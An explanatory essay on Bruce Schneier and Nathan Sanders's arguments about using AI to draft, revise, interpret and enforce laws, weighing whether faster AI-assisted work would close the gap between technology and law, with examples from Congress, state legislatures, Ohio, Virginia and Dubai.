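# Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders on using AI to speed up democratic governance

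## Schneier, Sanders and the gap between technology and law

Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders write about how artificial intelligence (AI) is changing how democracies make, carry out and argue about laws. Schneier is a security technologist whose earlier books include *Data and Goliath* and *A Hacker's Mind*, which extends the idea of hacking from computers to tax codes, elections and other systems of rules. Sanders is a data scientist who started in astrophysics and now works to bring more people into policymaking. According to Data & Society's *A Roadmap for Rewiring Democracy in the Age of AI* (2025), he co-founded MAPLE, the Massachusetts Platform for Legislative Engagement, which helps residents testify to their state legislature.

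MIT Press published Schneier and Sanders's *Rewiring Democracy* in October 2025. It has 43 short chapters in seven parts. Part I introduces AI and the authors' model of democracy, and Part II covers campaigns and politicians. Part III is about how legislators might use AI to listen to constituents, write and negotiate bills, and write more complex laws than people manage now. Part IV covers administration, from serving the public to enforcing regulations, and Part V covers the courts. Part VI is about citizens, who might use AI to follow the news, watch their government, organize, or even have it act for them politically. Part VII sets out what Schneier and Sanders think has to change for any of this to help democracy.

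Schneier and Sanders have said things that support parts of the argument that AI will let the law catch up with technology, and other things that count against it.

### The pacing gap

The pacing gap, which legal scholars usually call the pacing problem, is the lag between a technology's development and the laws and rules that govern it. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) traces the history of a good example, the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Congress passed the act in 1986 to catch people who broke into government computers, when few people were familiar with computers. Among other things, it made "exceeding authorized access" a crime. In 1996 Congress extended the act to practically any machine connected to the internet. Computers then spread through offices, employers made rules about using them, and a worker who checked personal email against company policy could arguably be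 breaking a federal anti-hacking law.

Federal appeals courts disagreed about this for years. The Supreme Court settled the matter only in 2021, in *Van Buren v. United States*, the case of a police officer who searched a license plate database for personal reasons. By six votes to three, the justices held that people exceed their authorized access only when they obtain information they had no right to obtain, not when they misuse information that is open to them. The ruling came 35 years after the act and 25 years after the amendment that had made the problem serious.

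People disagree about how much a lag like this matters and what to do about it. Schneier gave his view in an April 2023 keynote at the RSA Conference, a computer security gathering, and published the transcript as *Rethinking Democracy for the Age of AI* (2023). He said the political and economic systems of the mid-18th century are poorly suited to the 21st century and can't keep up with fast-changing, disruptive technologies. He described representative government as the best that the period's technology allowed, because travel and communication were hard and people had to send one of their number far away to pass laws in their name.

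Schneier listed three core problems, and slowness was not one of them. The first was that incentives reward small groups at the expense of everyone else. The second was that the rules are full of loopholes, which the rich exploit and then prevent anyone from closing. The third was that the law mostly reacts after the event, which was tolerable only while the damage one person could do was limited. If people constantly find loopholes and mistakes can be catastrophic, as these problems imply, government has to respond quickly. Schneier imagined a court telling the investor Peter Thiel that a Roth IRA, a tax-sheltered retirement account, was never meant to shield $5 billion, and ordering him to pay the tax. He warned that where governance does not fit a technology, the technology's own systems end up governing, as when Twitter became the effective arbiter of free speech. He admitted that people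 can hack agile government too, and called the talk a work in progress.

Karen Kornbluh, who writes the newsletter *AI Accountability Project*, is more urgent and more specific. In *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, Kornbluh (2026) wants Congress and the states to write AI companies' duties directly into statute. In her account, leaving vague laws to expert agencies was already failing because of industry influence and slow procedure, and the Supreme Court has since weakened the agencies further. She would still have an expert agency for AI, but give it firm deadlines and have default rules take effect if it misses them, as Congress did for hazardous waste. This changes who gains from delay, because a company that stalls the agency gets the default rule anyway. Her plan doesn't require AI to write or administer the law.

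Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, accepts that the gap exists. He thinks it is worst in agency rulemaking, where layers of analysis, review and expected litigation can delay a rule until it is out of date. But he concludes that lawmakers should not try to keep up with technology at all, because they cannot know enough about where it is heading and the largest companies will shape any rules that result. A statute aimed at one technology may also lock in early designs and shut out better ones. He would rather leave most new harms to the general law of fraud, contract and injury, which judges can extend case by case.

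The history of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act doesn't fully support either Dickinson or Kornbluh. Dickinson rightly presents it as a warning about technology-specific statutes, but the courts, the institution he trusts most, took decades to fix the problem. Kornbluh's deadlines might not have helped either, because Congress did have a hacking law in place early. It failed to revise that law once computers had become common.

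Much of the disagreement is about how much harm waiting would do. Dickinson cites past alarms over the printing press, elevators and magazines, when waiting would have done little harm. Kornbluh worries about attacks planned with a chatbot's help and AI systems escaping human control, and a court that acts after such harm is not much use. Dickinson's case seems stronger for defamation or deceptive web design than for dangers of that size. On these larger dangers, Schneier's keynote puts him closer to Kornbluh.

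In Big Think's interview with both men, *AI Is a Power Amplifier*, Schneier said that technology outpacing regulation was a bigger problem than AI. Sanders replied that he did not think policymakers needed to keep up with technical advances or should be expected to. He distinguished rules tied to the technology, such as limits on a model's size or the computation used to train it, from rules about what people may do with it, and said the book firmly favors the second kind. The Chinese developer DeepSeek had shown that a capable model could need far fewer resources, and a development like that can make a computation limit outdated. Rules about conduct should need less updating, but they can become outdated too. One example is the rule against "exceeding authorized access", which aged badly because the conduct around it changed.

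### Speed and three other dimensions

Schneier and Sanders expect AI to differ from human work in speed, scale, scope and sophistication. Schneier named these four dimensions of change in *Ten Ways AI Will Change Democracy* (2023), and both men have used them since. Sanders told Big Think that speed means making decisions faster, scale means performing more tasks at the same time, and scope means performing more types of task. Sophistication, he said, means taking more factors into account than people can, since a person holds perhaps five to seven ideas in mind at once.

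In a 2024 speech, *How AI Will Change Democracy*, Schneier gave a democratic example of each. For speed, he chose arbitration. Two business partners who disagreed could get an AI ruling in minutes, several times a day if they liked, and he wondered whether they would lose the ability to settle things themselves. For scale, he chose legal work, where cheap AI lawyers would let many more people sue and could swamp the courts. His example of scope was enforcement. If AI watched cameras in every slaughterhouse, for instance, some rules would become impossible to evade, and powerful companies would care much more about what those rules contained. For sophistication, he chose lawmaking. Legislators could vote on details that they now leave to an executive agency, taking power back from the executive branch.

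In each case Schneier asks whether a change of degree becomes a change of kind. Software trades stocks as human traders do, but so fast that high-speed trading is a different activity. His discussion of lawsuits best shows how this can happen. Suing someone is expensive today, so a lawsuit signals that the plaintiff is serious. If the cost falls to nothing, that signal disappears. The legal system had been relying on the expense as a safeguard, though nobody designed it as one. Similarly, drivers put up with traffic law partly because the police catch so few violations.

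Schneier sets no threshold for when this happens, and told Big Think that it depends heavily on the application, so the test is a guide to where to look but predicts little by itself. The four labels are also loose. In the 2024 speech, enforcement illustrated scope and legal work illustrated scale. The publisher's summary of the book instead puts enforcement under scale, and uses speed for lawyers and judges and scope for citizens. The dimensions cover harms as well as benefits. *Algorithmic Optimism, Democratic Reality* (2025), a review of the book, quotes a passage in which Schneier and Sanders apply the same four words to bias, discrimination and exploitation by governments.

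### Democracy as an information system

All four dimensions describe ways of handling information, which matters to Schneier and Sanders because of how they define democracy. *AI Has a Democracy Problem* (Eubanks, 2025), a review in *Nature*, quotes the book's definition of democracy as "an information system for turning individual preferences into group policy decisions". Schneier and Sanders add that the system then carries out those decisions. For example, people have different views on what a tax rate should be, and they express them through elections, opinion polls, public comments, lobbying and protest. The system turns these views into a single rate, and an agency then has to collect the tax. In his keynote, Schneier also included feedback on how well a decision is working, so that the system can correct itself.

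The model comes from security research. In *Defending Democratic Mechanisms and Institutions against Disinformation Attacks*, Farrell and Schneier used it to explain why democracies are vulnerable to certain information attacks that autocracies naturally resist. An engineer protecting a system asks what goes in, what happens to it and where someone could interfere. Answering the same questions shows where AI might be used. Because the definition includes carrying out decisions, a benefits office is as much a part of democracy as a parliament, and a faster benefits decision counts as an improvement to democracy. Eubanks and others object that people form their preferences through politics and do not simply bring them to it. Schneier had made the same point in the keynote.

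### Three claims about speed

Three separate claims are easy to run together here:

1. Government is too slow.
2. AI can make some of its tasks faster.
3. Faster tasks would close the pacing gap.

Schneier has said for years that government is too slow. In *Hackers Used to Be Humans. Soon, AIs Will Hack Humanity* (2021), he warned that AI could find dozens or thousands of tax loopholes, and that spotting them would do no good if updating the tax code took years. The 2023 keynote and the Big Think interview contain the same complaint about rules that lag behind events.

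Sanders is more concerned with delays in applying existing rules. He told Big Think that tens of thousands of Americans die every year while waiting for a disability benefits payout. A government could clear that backlog and still have no law on a new technology, so slow offices are not evidence of a pacing gap between technology and law, and fixing one problem would not necessarily fix the other.

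Schneier and Sanders both say that AI can speed up some tasks, and they are clearest about this when discussing administration. In *Democracy 2.0*, a summary of their book for the Next Big Idea Club, they count faster administrative decisions among the responsible uses of AI. On the Democracy Works podcast episode *How AI is changing democracy* (2026), Schneier described a cautious version in which an AI system may approve a benefit but never refuse one, so that it clears the easy cases and leaves the hard ones to people. Sanders would have the law require shorter waits for routine decisions without requiring AI, so an agency could hire more staff instead.

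Schneier and Sanders are more guarded about legislation. In *AI Will Write Complex Laws* (2025), they acknowledge that speed sometimes matters, such as when a new governing party wants to revise many laws at once. The essay also describes legislators using AI to "keep pace" with the growing complexity of their own lawmaking, rather than with technology.

AI could be a remedy for slow law if doing tasks faster closed the pacing gap. Schneier and Sanders do not make that claim in the Big Think or Democracy Works interviews or in their digest of the book for the Next Big Idea Club, and the publisher's summary does not include it. Schneier came nearest to it in 2021, when he expected AI to favor defenders in the long run because governments could use it to find loopholes in a tax code and patch them before the code took effect. But this applies only to flaws in new rules. He treated older rules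 already in force as a separate danger that called for institutions able to respond quickly, and when Harvard Magazine profiled him in *Prepare for AI Hackers*, he was not sure how such institutions would work.

Schneier's blog post *AIs Hacking the Law* (2026) quotes researchers who have already used language models to find a substantial number of vulnerabilities in German law, none of them previously recorded as far as the researchers knew. They suggested that lawmakers might need advanced AI of their own to make new legislation harder to exploit. But people looking for loopholes can use the same tools. If AI speeds up the discovery of loopholes more than it speeds up the votes needed to close them, government can fall further behind even while working faster than before.

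Other statements by Schneier and Sanders count directly against the idea that speed is the remedy. In *AI-Generated Law Isn't Necessarily a Terrible Idea* (2025), they called it "misguided" for Dubai's ruler to present faster lawmaking as a main benefit of AI, since drafting rarely delays a law. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act supports their argument, because the long wait for *Van Buren* was for judges to agree on what a few words meant.

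Their most recent proposal for keeping the law current relies on regular review by Congress rather than on AI. In *A Three-Point Plan for AI Regulation*, an essay written for *The Guardian* after the November 2026 elections, Schneier and Sanders expected changes in the technology to cast doubt on whatever rules Congress chose. They urged it to pass a federal minimum standard anyway, perhaps based on California's framework, and to review it and make it more specific at least once a year.

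## Using AI to draft and amend bills

Schneier and Sanders pointed out in *AI Will Write Complex Laws* that a single legislator or aide can start using a chatbot to write bills without any change to the legislature's rules, and that other members may not know. This happened in Porto Alegre, Brazil, in 2023, when city council member Ramiro Rosário used ChatGPT on an ordinance about replacing water meters and didn't tell his colleagues, who passed it unanimously. In *AI-Generated Law*, the Schneier on Security blog version of their May 2025 essay, they describe this as the first known case of AI writing an enacted law. They approve of this kind of help, but think Rosário should have disclosed it before the vote. Since nobody voted against the ordinance, it is weak evidence of how AI would do on a contested bill.

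Use has spread quickly since then, although the figures are less reliable than they look. In *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) wrote that 20% of state-level legislative staff in the United States reported using AI and another 40% were considering it. The 20% appears to come from a 2024 survey by the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL). That survey drew 79 responses from 40 states, according to Route Fifty's *State officials should use ‘safety goggles’ when implementing AI, Minnesota official says* (2025), so 20% would be about 16 people.

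The 2025 survey put the share at 44%. Route Fifty reported that 16 respondents had an office AI policy in both years. McNally wrote in *A State of the Art Welcome*, a 2026 newsletter for state legislatures, that the share of offices with one rose from 20% to 23.5%. Both reports can be right if the 2025 survey had only about 68 responses. NCSL's Will Clark thinks the true level of use is higher, because some staff won't admit to it.

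At the federal level, the consultancy Penta Group surveyed 2,060 policymakers and senior staff. *AI use surges among policymakers* (Hawkins, 2026) reported that 27% said AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025. That question was about forming opinions, so it doesn't measure how many draft with AI.

### From research to the vote

AI most obviously saves time on research, especially for legislators with few staff. About 60 staff help South Dakota's lawmakers with research and drafting. Kent Roe, a farmland appraiser who sits in the state's House of Representatives, told The Economist (*Artificial intelligence is creeping into American lawmaking*, 2026) that he uses the chatbot Grok to find similar laws in other states and to check drafts for constitutional problems. He sometimes runs a prompt ten or even a hundred times to see which answer holds up. Nick Hoheisel, a Kansas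 representative, said that research that used to take hours now takes minutes, but that the models invent things most often about case law.

One congressional subcommittee used AI to suggest hearing witnesses and help write questions for them, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026) reported that the Library of Congress has asked for $5.4 million for a platform to build and manage AI models for Congress's research service.

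*Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) by State Legislatures* (Clark, 2024), a slide presentation for NCSL, lists a Massachusetts bill on generative AI that its sponsor wrote with ChatGPT. It also lists an Alaska legislator who had Microsoft's Bing AI draft an amendment to a bill on money transmission, and then a bill to legalize gambling on the state's ferries. Such drafts began partly as publicity, but the work has become more routine. A Republican aide told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he writes appropriations amendments with Microsoft's Copilot, one of three AI products available to Senate staff, according to Roll Call's *Congress has been slow on AI. This staffer tried his own thing* (2026).

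In January 2025 Schneier and Sanders wrote that AI still had some way to go before it mastered complex legal and policy issues. Models have since improved a great deal. They can process far longer documents and, as agents, often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. But skill at software is only partial evidence of skill at drafting law, because programmers can run a program to see whether it works and nobody can test a bill that way.

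AI is better suited to checking a draft for consistency. Schneier and Sanders give the example of an insurance bill that lists the same categories of disaster many times but leaves one out in one place. A tired reader may miss the omission, and such mistakes can have large consequences. In 2015, a mistake in four words of the Affordable Care Act nearly ended health coverage for more than 7 million Americans, but the Supreme Court excused it.

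The US House Clerk introduced the Comparative Print Suite in 2022. The Brennan Center's *Congress Must Keep Pace with AI* (2024) describes how it uses language-processing software to show how an amendment would change a bill, or how a bill would change current law. Schneier and Sanders add that by 2024 the Clerk's office was also using AI to speed up cost estimates.

Legislatures can receive large numbers of amendments, and AI tools also mostly help sort and explain these. Italy's parliament uses AI to group amendments with similar wording. According to Schneier and Sanders, the French government built a model to help its parliament consider amendments. This example fits a little awkwardly with their hope that AI will strengthen legislatures, because the French parliament depends on a tool that the executive made.

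There is less actual use of AI in negotiation to report. *Algorithmic Optimism, Democratic Reality* describes a chapter of *Rewiring Democracy* in which every legislator has an AI assistant that helps them bargain with many colleagues at once, after which AI removes contradictions from the revised text. The review criticizes the book for listing products without assessing how well they perform. That seems fair for this chapter, which is largely about things that might happen. When it is time to vote, AI can summarize a bill hundreds of pages long and answer a member's questions about its effect on their district, but members still have to decide how to vote.

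### Whether faster drafting makes faster law

The United Arab Emirates has made the boldest promise about speed. On April 14, 2025, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the ruler of Dubai, announced that a new Regulatory Intelligence Office would use AI to suggest regular updates to the law and issue legislation up to 70% faster. The system would connect to the courts and the public administration. It is part of a plan to make the government "AI-native" by 2027, at a cost of more than $3 billion.

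According to Schneier and Sanders, people still have to propose a law, amend it, trade concessions and agree, which takes much longer than drafting, so drafting isn't the bottleneck.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a bill takes 300 days from proposal to final vote, and drafting takes 30 of them. Cutting the drafting time by 70% saves 21 days, or 7% of the total. Even if drafting took no time, the bill would still need 270 days. To make the whole process 70% shorter, the government would have to save 210 days, at least 180 of them from debate, bargaining and voting.

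The result depends heavily on the assumption that drafting takes 30 of the 300 days, and Schneier and Sanders don't give a measured figure. Drafting's share could be larger in the Emirates, a federation of monarchies whose people do not directly elect legislators. If drafting took 200 days, the same 70% cut would save 140 days, nearly half the total. Schneier and Sanders answer that even a small ruling elite has to bargain.

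Figures from the US House support them. The House Office of Legislative Counsel employs the lawyers who turn members' ideas into statutory language. In the Congress of 2023 and 2024, it prepared 30,494 bills, almost three times the 10,564 that members introduced, according to *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026). Some of the extra drafts may be versions of the same bill, but the House isn't short of drafts.

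AI may even have moved work onto these lawyers. Stan summarizes a Politico investigation, based on interviews with eight current and former officials, which found that congressional staff and outside groups were sending the office bills written with Claude and ChatGPT. Someone who has advised the office said that its lawyers spend longer fixing such a bill than they would writing it from scratch. This is one anonymous person's impression, and it may not hold for every kind of bill. But it is plausible, because AI lets the sender draft a bill quickly and leaves the lawyers to fix it.

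The office was already under strain. It has hired many new attorneys, so the average experience of its attorneys has fallen by 22% since the 2019–2020 Congress, and 58% of its attorneys have served for less than a decade. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) argues that AI drafts are only the latest stage of a long decline in the expertise that Congress applies to policies before they become law.

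In *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, Decker found that members of Congress had adopted AI widely but were no more productive once he controlled for their earlier productivity. The bills they proposed were no different either. This could mean that drafting is not the main obstacle to getting more done, or that offices use AI mostly for speeches. Decker did find that speeches written with AI were substantially more socially progressive, even after he controlled for the member's ideology.

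Schneier and Sanders make an exception for a change of government. A party that has just won power may already agree on much of what it wants to undo, but the number of laws to rewrite can slow it down. AI could help with revision on that scale, and Ohio has already tried this on its administrative code. They say this could make policy more responsive to voters, or make politics less stable. The next government could use the same tools to reverse everything just as fast.

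Requests to the House's drafting office were 72% higher in 2025 than in 2023, according to Gizmodo's *It's Absolutely Terrifying*. AI may explain part of the rise, but 2025 was also the first year of a new administration whose party controlled both chambers.

### Complex law and the power of agencies

Schneier and Sanders think AI will change what laws contain more than how fast they pass. Instead of telling an agency to set safe limits on a pollutant, a complex law might itself set the limit for each type of factory, with dates and exceptions. Few legislative offices have the staff to write such detailed laws, but a language model can produce passable text on subjects as different as crop-harvesting machinery and street lighting, and can keep track of thousands of pages. Schneier and Sanders expect AI to outline rules for dozens or even thousands of special cases.

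They cite two studies to show that legislators want such help. In one, researchers compared bills from state legislatures across the country to see which borrowed text from other states or from lobbyists' model bills. The legislatures with the fewest resources borrowed the most. Schneier and Sanders infer that legislators who lack staff will take drafting help from whoever offers it, which today often means lobbyists.

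The other study looked at federal laws enacted between 1993 and 2014. It measured complexity by how precisely a law sets out which branches, agencies and officials share the power to carry it out. Significant laws were 65% more complex when the opposing party controlled at least one chamber of Congress than when the president's party controlled both. Legislators at the ideological extremes were also more likely to introduce complex bills. The researchers' explanation is that members who distrust the executive want to leave it as little discretion as possible.

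Divided government has become normal. By Schneier and Sanders's count, it occurred in 7 of the 34 Congresses from the start of the 20th century to about 1970, and in 20 of the 28 since. However, the 65% figure is a correlation about how a law divides up authority, and it doesn't show that Congress also wants thousands of special cases.

The Supreme Court added another pressure in June 2024 when it ended *Chevron* deference, the doctrine that courts should accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The doctrine had let Congress write vague laws and leave agencies to fill in the rest. Congress now has to either explicitly delegate the details to an agency or write them itself. Schneier and Sanders predict that it will use AI to write more of them, taking back power from the agencies, as Schneier had suggested in his 2024 speech.

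This is plausible but far from certain. Schneier and Sanders admit that members of Congress often prefer to be vague because it leaves the hard choices to someone else. AI can make detail easier to write without making members willing to take the blame for it. When they stay vague, the end of *Chevron* gives more power to judges and to companies that want to challenge a regulation in court.

Robert Diab, a law professor who reviewed Schneier and Sanders's book, thinks laws often pass only because they are vague. Lawmakers who can't agree on a key provision leave it ambiguous for the courts to resolve, so he doubts that AI can do much to make contested laws clearer. His point also strengthens the bottleneck argument, because more detailed bills might take longer to pass. Every detail is something to disagree about, and a program that flags each unclear phrase could reopen a compromise that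 depended on the ambiguity.

A reader of Schneier's blog, signing as Felix, made a sharper objection. If AI faithfully applies a legislator's general principle to a thousand cases, the law could have just stated the principle, and if AI applies it badly, the result is a thousand errors. But a general principle leaves each case to an agency or a judge, and legislators add detail to take those decisions away from them. Legislators may also want exceptions that follow from no principle, because they agreed to them in exchange for someone's vote.

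Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, is more worried that language models learn from existing laws. In *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*, McQue quotes him as saying that legislators who rely on the models may therefore save a little time "at the cost of conformity to what we’ve done in the past."

An example from Vermont fits his concern, though Monique Priestley, the state representative involved, sees it as a success. She was using AI to compare how states protect the data they hold, and it pointed her to a privacy law. After contacting the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, she introduced a bill based on California's version. A small legislature had again borrowed text, but from another state's law rather than from a lobbyist, which is probably an improvement. The risk seems greater for new technology, where old wording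 may be inadequate. A legislator can ask a model for different wording, but has to know that the usual wording is inadequate.

Complex law could also make the pacing gap worse. An agency can change a limit it has set, though slowly, but only Congress can change a limit written into a statute. Marci Harris of the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that helps legislatures modernize, distinguishes between Congress falling behind technology, behind the executive branch and behind modern practice in its own offices. Detailed statutes might help Congress keep up with the executive branch but leave it further behind technology, unless it revises them far more often than it does now.

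### Microlegislation and lobbyists

AI that can write a thousand special cases into a bill can also help someone hide one there. The political scientist Amy McKay uses the term "microlegislation" for very small, hard-to-notice changes to legal text that benefit a particular interest. Suppose a tax bill gives a credit to factories opened after July 1, and an amendment moves the date to June 1. Few people would notice the change, but it could be worth millions to a company that opened a factory on June 10.

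A team of lobbyists may need days or weeks to draft such changes and work out what each would be worth to a client. Schneier and Sanders warned in March 2023 that AI could do this work almost instantly and very cheaply, as The Washington Times (2023) reported. The best place for these changes is a large bill that Congress feels it must pass. They also expected lobbyists to reach further into state and local politics, where winning a seat costs tens of thousands of dollars rather than millions, so one donor can have a lot of influence.

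They had not seen a lobbying firm do this at the time. By early 2024 a company was advertising software that could search the annual defense bill, more than 2,500 pages long, for the parts relevant to each of a lobbyist's clients, and then email congressional staff about them. By 2026 outside groups were sending Congress whole bills written with AI. This doesn't prove that anyone has used AI to hide a loophole, but a successful one would be hard to find.

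Schneier and Sanders also hope that AI will make legislators less dependent on lobbyists. They would rather a member use a trustworthy AI tool, under the member's sole control, to turn principles into legal language than rely on a lobbyist working for a corporate client. Priestley's experience is some evidence for this. She told The Economist that she uses AI to check lobbyists' statements while they testify and has caught some of them lying.

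Sole control is hard to get, though, because legislators mostly use commercial chatbots, and the companies that make them have a strong interest in how legislatures regulate AI. Priestley told McQue that she worries about a company biasing its model's answers. That risk is one reason Schneier and Sanders want public AI, built under public control.

On balance, AI seems likely to help lobbyists hide changes in bills more than it helps legislators find them, because legislators have to catch every phrase that matters and a lobbyist needs to get only one past them. Lobbyists also have campaign money and personal access, and AI doesn't change that. *Algorithmic Optimism, Democratic Reality* predicts that AI-assisted lawmaking will be "the status quo on steroids", and quotes Schneier and Sanders's own view that more efficient use of resources "especially benefits those with the most resources."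 Legislators with almost no staff may still gain more from AI than they lose, particularly in judging what lobbyists say in public.

Schneier and Sanders propose that lobbyists disclose more about their activity, and that AI be used to look for unusual lobbying money around particular amendments. Schneier conceded in 2023 that wealthy interests might also be best placed to use detection tools. Disclosure, by contrast, doesn't depend on having the better software. Priestley points to a simpler weakness, which is that a committee chair could accept a lobbyist's AI-written amendment without any legislative lawyer reading it. She knew of no case of this happening. A legislature could require its lawyers to review every amendment, but the US House's lawyers prepared 21,484 amendments in the 2023–2024 Congress, on top of the bills.

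## Using AI to revise, interpret and enforce rules

After a law passes, someone has to update it, interpret it in each case and carry it out. AI can speed up all of this work, but that narrows the pacing gap only where the work itself was causing the delay.

### Clearing out old rules

In 2020, Ohio began using AI to clean up its administrative code, the collected regulations of its agencies. Jon Husted, then the lieutenant governor, ran the project. According to Axios' *Ohio uses AI to eliminate unnecessary words in state administrative code* (2024), his team uploaded the regulations to RegExplorer, a tool from the consultancy Deloitte, and prompted it to identify outdated and duplicate sections. Chow (2020) reported that staff would review the results and decide what was actually redundant, and that the state had capped the cost at $1.2 million.

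The tool found thousands of pages of rules for lottery games that nobody had played in decades, and many requirements that people deal with state offices in person. Husted's office credits the project with removing 2.2 million words by the end of 2023. Husted put the code at about 17.4 million words, which would make the cut about 13%. But the Galion Inquirer reported that the Mercatus Center, a research group at George Mason University, had counted 15.2 million words in the 2018 code. The difference between the two totals is as large as the reported cut, so the percentage is only a rough estimate.

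It is also hard to say how much of Ohio's later progress is due to AI. A separate state law required 28 agencies to cut their regulatory restrictions by 30% by June 2025. All but two have done so, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *Agencies Submit Third Year Regulatory Reduction Reports* (2025), which relies on the agencies' own reports. Ohio treats words such as "shall" and "must" as signs of a restriction, so an agency might lower its count by rewording a rule without loosening it.

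Legislators tried to stop some agencies from counting such rewording as a cut, but the governor vetoed the provision, according to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission's *H.B. 96 Final Analysis*. Another proposal in the bill would have made each agency report its real cuts and its word swaps separately, which would have let outsiders check the totals, but an amendment in the Ohio General Assembly removed it.

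Virginia's project is newer and its results are easier to analyze. In 2025 the state gave the startup Vulcan Technologies a three-month, $150,000 contract. According to VPM News' *Youngkin turns to AI firm* (2025), Vulcan's software divides state regulations, state law and federal law into separate provisions. Thousands of AI agents then work in parallel to find possible changes and draft new wording. The agencies receive the results and decide what to cut.

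By January 2026, Virginia agencies had streamlined 35.7% of the state's regulatory requirements, according to the Office of Regulatory Management's *End of Administration Report* (2026). That figure includes rules that agencies loosened but kept. For instance, when a licensing board cut the training hours for cosmetologists from 1,500 to 1,000, it got credit for a third of a requirement.

Most of the reduction came before the AI review. Route Fifty's *Virginia looks to AI to ‘supercharge’ streamlining regulatory requirements* (2025) reported that the reduction had already reached 26.8% when Governor Glenn Youngkin ordered the review, so AI can account for at most about 9 percentage points. Agencies also cut their guidance documents by half, or 12 million words, almost entirely by deleting whole documents. The AI tool suggested shortening most documents by 10% to 50%, but many agencies told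 the office that they didn't have time to make more of these changes. The tool found possible cuts faster than people could act on them, much as faster drafting doesn't speed up the slow parts of lawmaking.

Youngkin's successor, Abigail Spanberger, ended the experiment. Her order of June 30, 2026, the Office of the Governor of Virginia's *Development and Review of State Agency Regulations* (2026), rescinds his AI order and all guidance on the pilot. It still requires agencies to review every regulation every four years and to consider how far technology has changed. This review is aimed directly at the pacing gap and doesn't depend on AI. But Youngkin's regulatory office complained that agencies had often treated it as a rubber stamp, and AI might have reduced the work enough to make serious reviews routine.

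Cary Coglianese, who directs the University of Pennsylvania's program on regulation, told VPM News that counting words or pages makes it easy to exaggerate deregulation. A quarter or more of the text may be material nobody reads, and deleting it may have no real economic benefit. Ohio's lottery rules seem to be a good example.

He also told McQue that a model needs reliable data on the problem that a regulation addresses. The text of a code can show that two safety rules overlap, for instance, but not whether either one prevents injuries. He warned that officials may trust the answers too much, because they arrive almost instantly, sound authoritative and don't show enough uncertainty. Coglianese suggests having trained people and AI models check the same drafts for errors and comparing the results. The totals from Ohio and Virginia don't show how often the tools were wrong, but Virginia's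 regulatory office found that comparing regulations with statutes was prone to false positives, because the regulations often don't cite all the laws behind them.

Husted, now a US senator, wants to do something similar with federal regulations. His Senate bill, the *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence to Streamline the Code of Federal Regulations Act* (2025), would have an AI system look for redundant or outdated regulations every year. Staff at the responsible agency would have 30 days to decide whether each one was redundant or outdated, and their decision would be final. The agency would then have another 30 days to remove the regulation or, if it was outdated, update it. FedScoop reported that House Republicans introduced a companion bill in January 2026.

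The bill comes closer to addressing the pacing gap than either state project, because it counts a regulation as outdated if advances in technology have made it inapplicable or unenforceable. But the bill also waives the normal federal procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposed change and considers public comments, and that waiver would probably account for most of the time saved. Congress could waive the procedure without using AI, and the public would still lose its chance to object.

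### An AI model as the law

Even a well-maintained legal code needs interpreting, which can take decades, as it did before *Van Buren*. Schneier and Sanders have discussed a much more radical use of AI, in which a statute would designate an AI model, as well as a text, as the authority on what the rule requires in each case.

Schneier's example in *How AI Will Change Democracy* is reckless driving. A speed limit is a specific rule, but someone has to judge whether driving is reckless. He imagines roughly this sequence:

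1. Engineers train a model on a large amount of street-camera footage until it recognizes, better than people can, the kinds of driving that tend to cause accidents.
2. The legislature passes a law that defines reckless driving as whatever the model identifies as reckless.
3. The model watches live cameras everywhere and applies that definition to every driver.

The model could not explain its criteria, so no driver, judge or legislator could read the rule. Schneier thought the same approach might work for market manipulation, medical malpractice and false advertising, but he did not know whether people would accept it.

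Sanders was more hopeful when he and Schneier discussed their book with the interviewer Scott Douglas Jacobsen. He said that written laws prove ambiguous and inflexible when people interpret them decades later, and that a model could clarify a law's intent "with unlimited precision" and interpret the law for any future case.

This use of AI comes closer than any other that Schneier and Sanders discuss to law that adapts without a new vote. If a new kind of vehicle appeared on the roads, police and courts applying a written law might take years to settle what counts as driving it recklessly. The model would give a verdict on the first day, but it would be extrapolating from footage that contained no such vehicles, so the verdict could be wrong. Someone would have to retrain the model on new footage to fix that, and this would change the law for everyone.

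The people who train the model would then make many of the decisions, including which footage to use, which accidents matter most and when risky driving becomes a crime. Suppose the model scores driving from 0 to 100 and treats anything above 90 as reckless. An engineer could lower the threshold to 85 in an afternoon, which might turn thousands more drivers into offenders. A legislature could insist on voting on every new version of the model, but that would bring back the delay the model was supposed to remove.

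Sanders's point about intent also assumes that legislators had an intent on the question at hand. Congress probably had no view on workers who check personal email at the office when it passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1986. A model designated as the law that year could have produced an answer decades before the Supreme Court did, but the answer would have come from the model's training, not from Congress. Detailed written laws might take power back from agencies, but making a model the law could give that power to whoever maintains the model.

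People who can't read a rule need another way to find out what it requires. They could receive microdirectives, which are instructions that a computer generates for one person in one situation. A driver's phone might display how fast to go on the way to work. Penney and Schneier (2023), in *AI Microdirectives Could Soon Be Used for Law Enforcement*, warn of a future in which the government sends people such instructions all day and uses any disobedience as evidence against them. They see an early version in the automated copyright takedown notices sent to websites.

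They worry most about freedom, because the system would have to watch everyone constantly, and research (some of it by Penney) has found that personalized legal threats make people less willing to speak and act freely. They also ask how a defendant could challenge the computer's interpretation of the law. Defendants in the United States have struggled for years to examine the software in Breathalyzers, which do a far simpler job. Penney and Schneier would allow automated personal enforcement only where it is less likely to intimidate people, such as in harmless administrative matters. By that standard, Schneier's reckless-driving law looks unacceptable, because it depends on cameras everywhere and could lead to criminal charges.

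In *The Death of Law?*, law professors Endicott and Yeung (2021) make a more basic objection, that personalized directives would replace law with what they call technological management. They admit that general rules are crude, since a rule always catches some harmless conduct, misses some harmful conduct and treats similar cases near the line very differently. But an official who applies a general rule can cite it as a reason, which distinguishes the decision from a whim.

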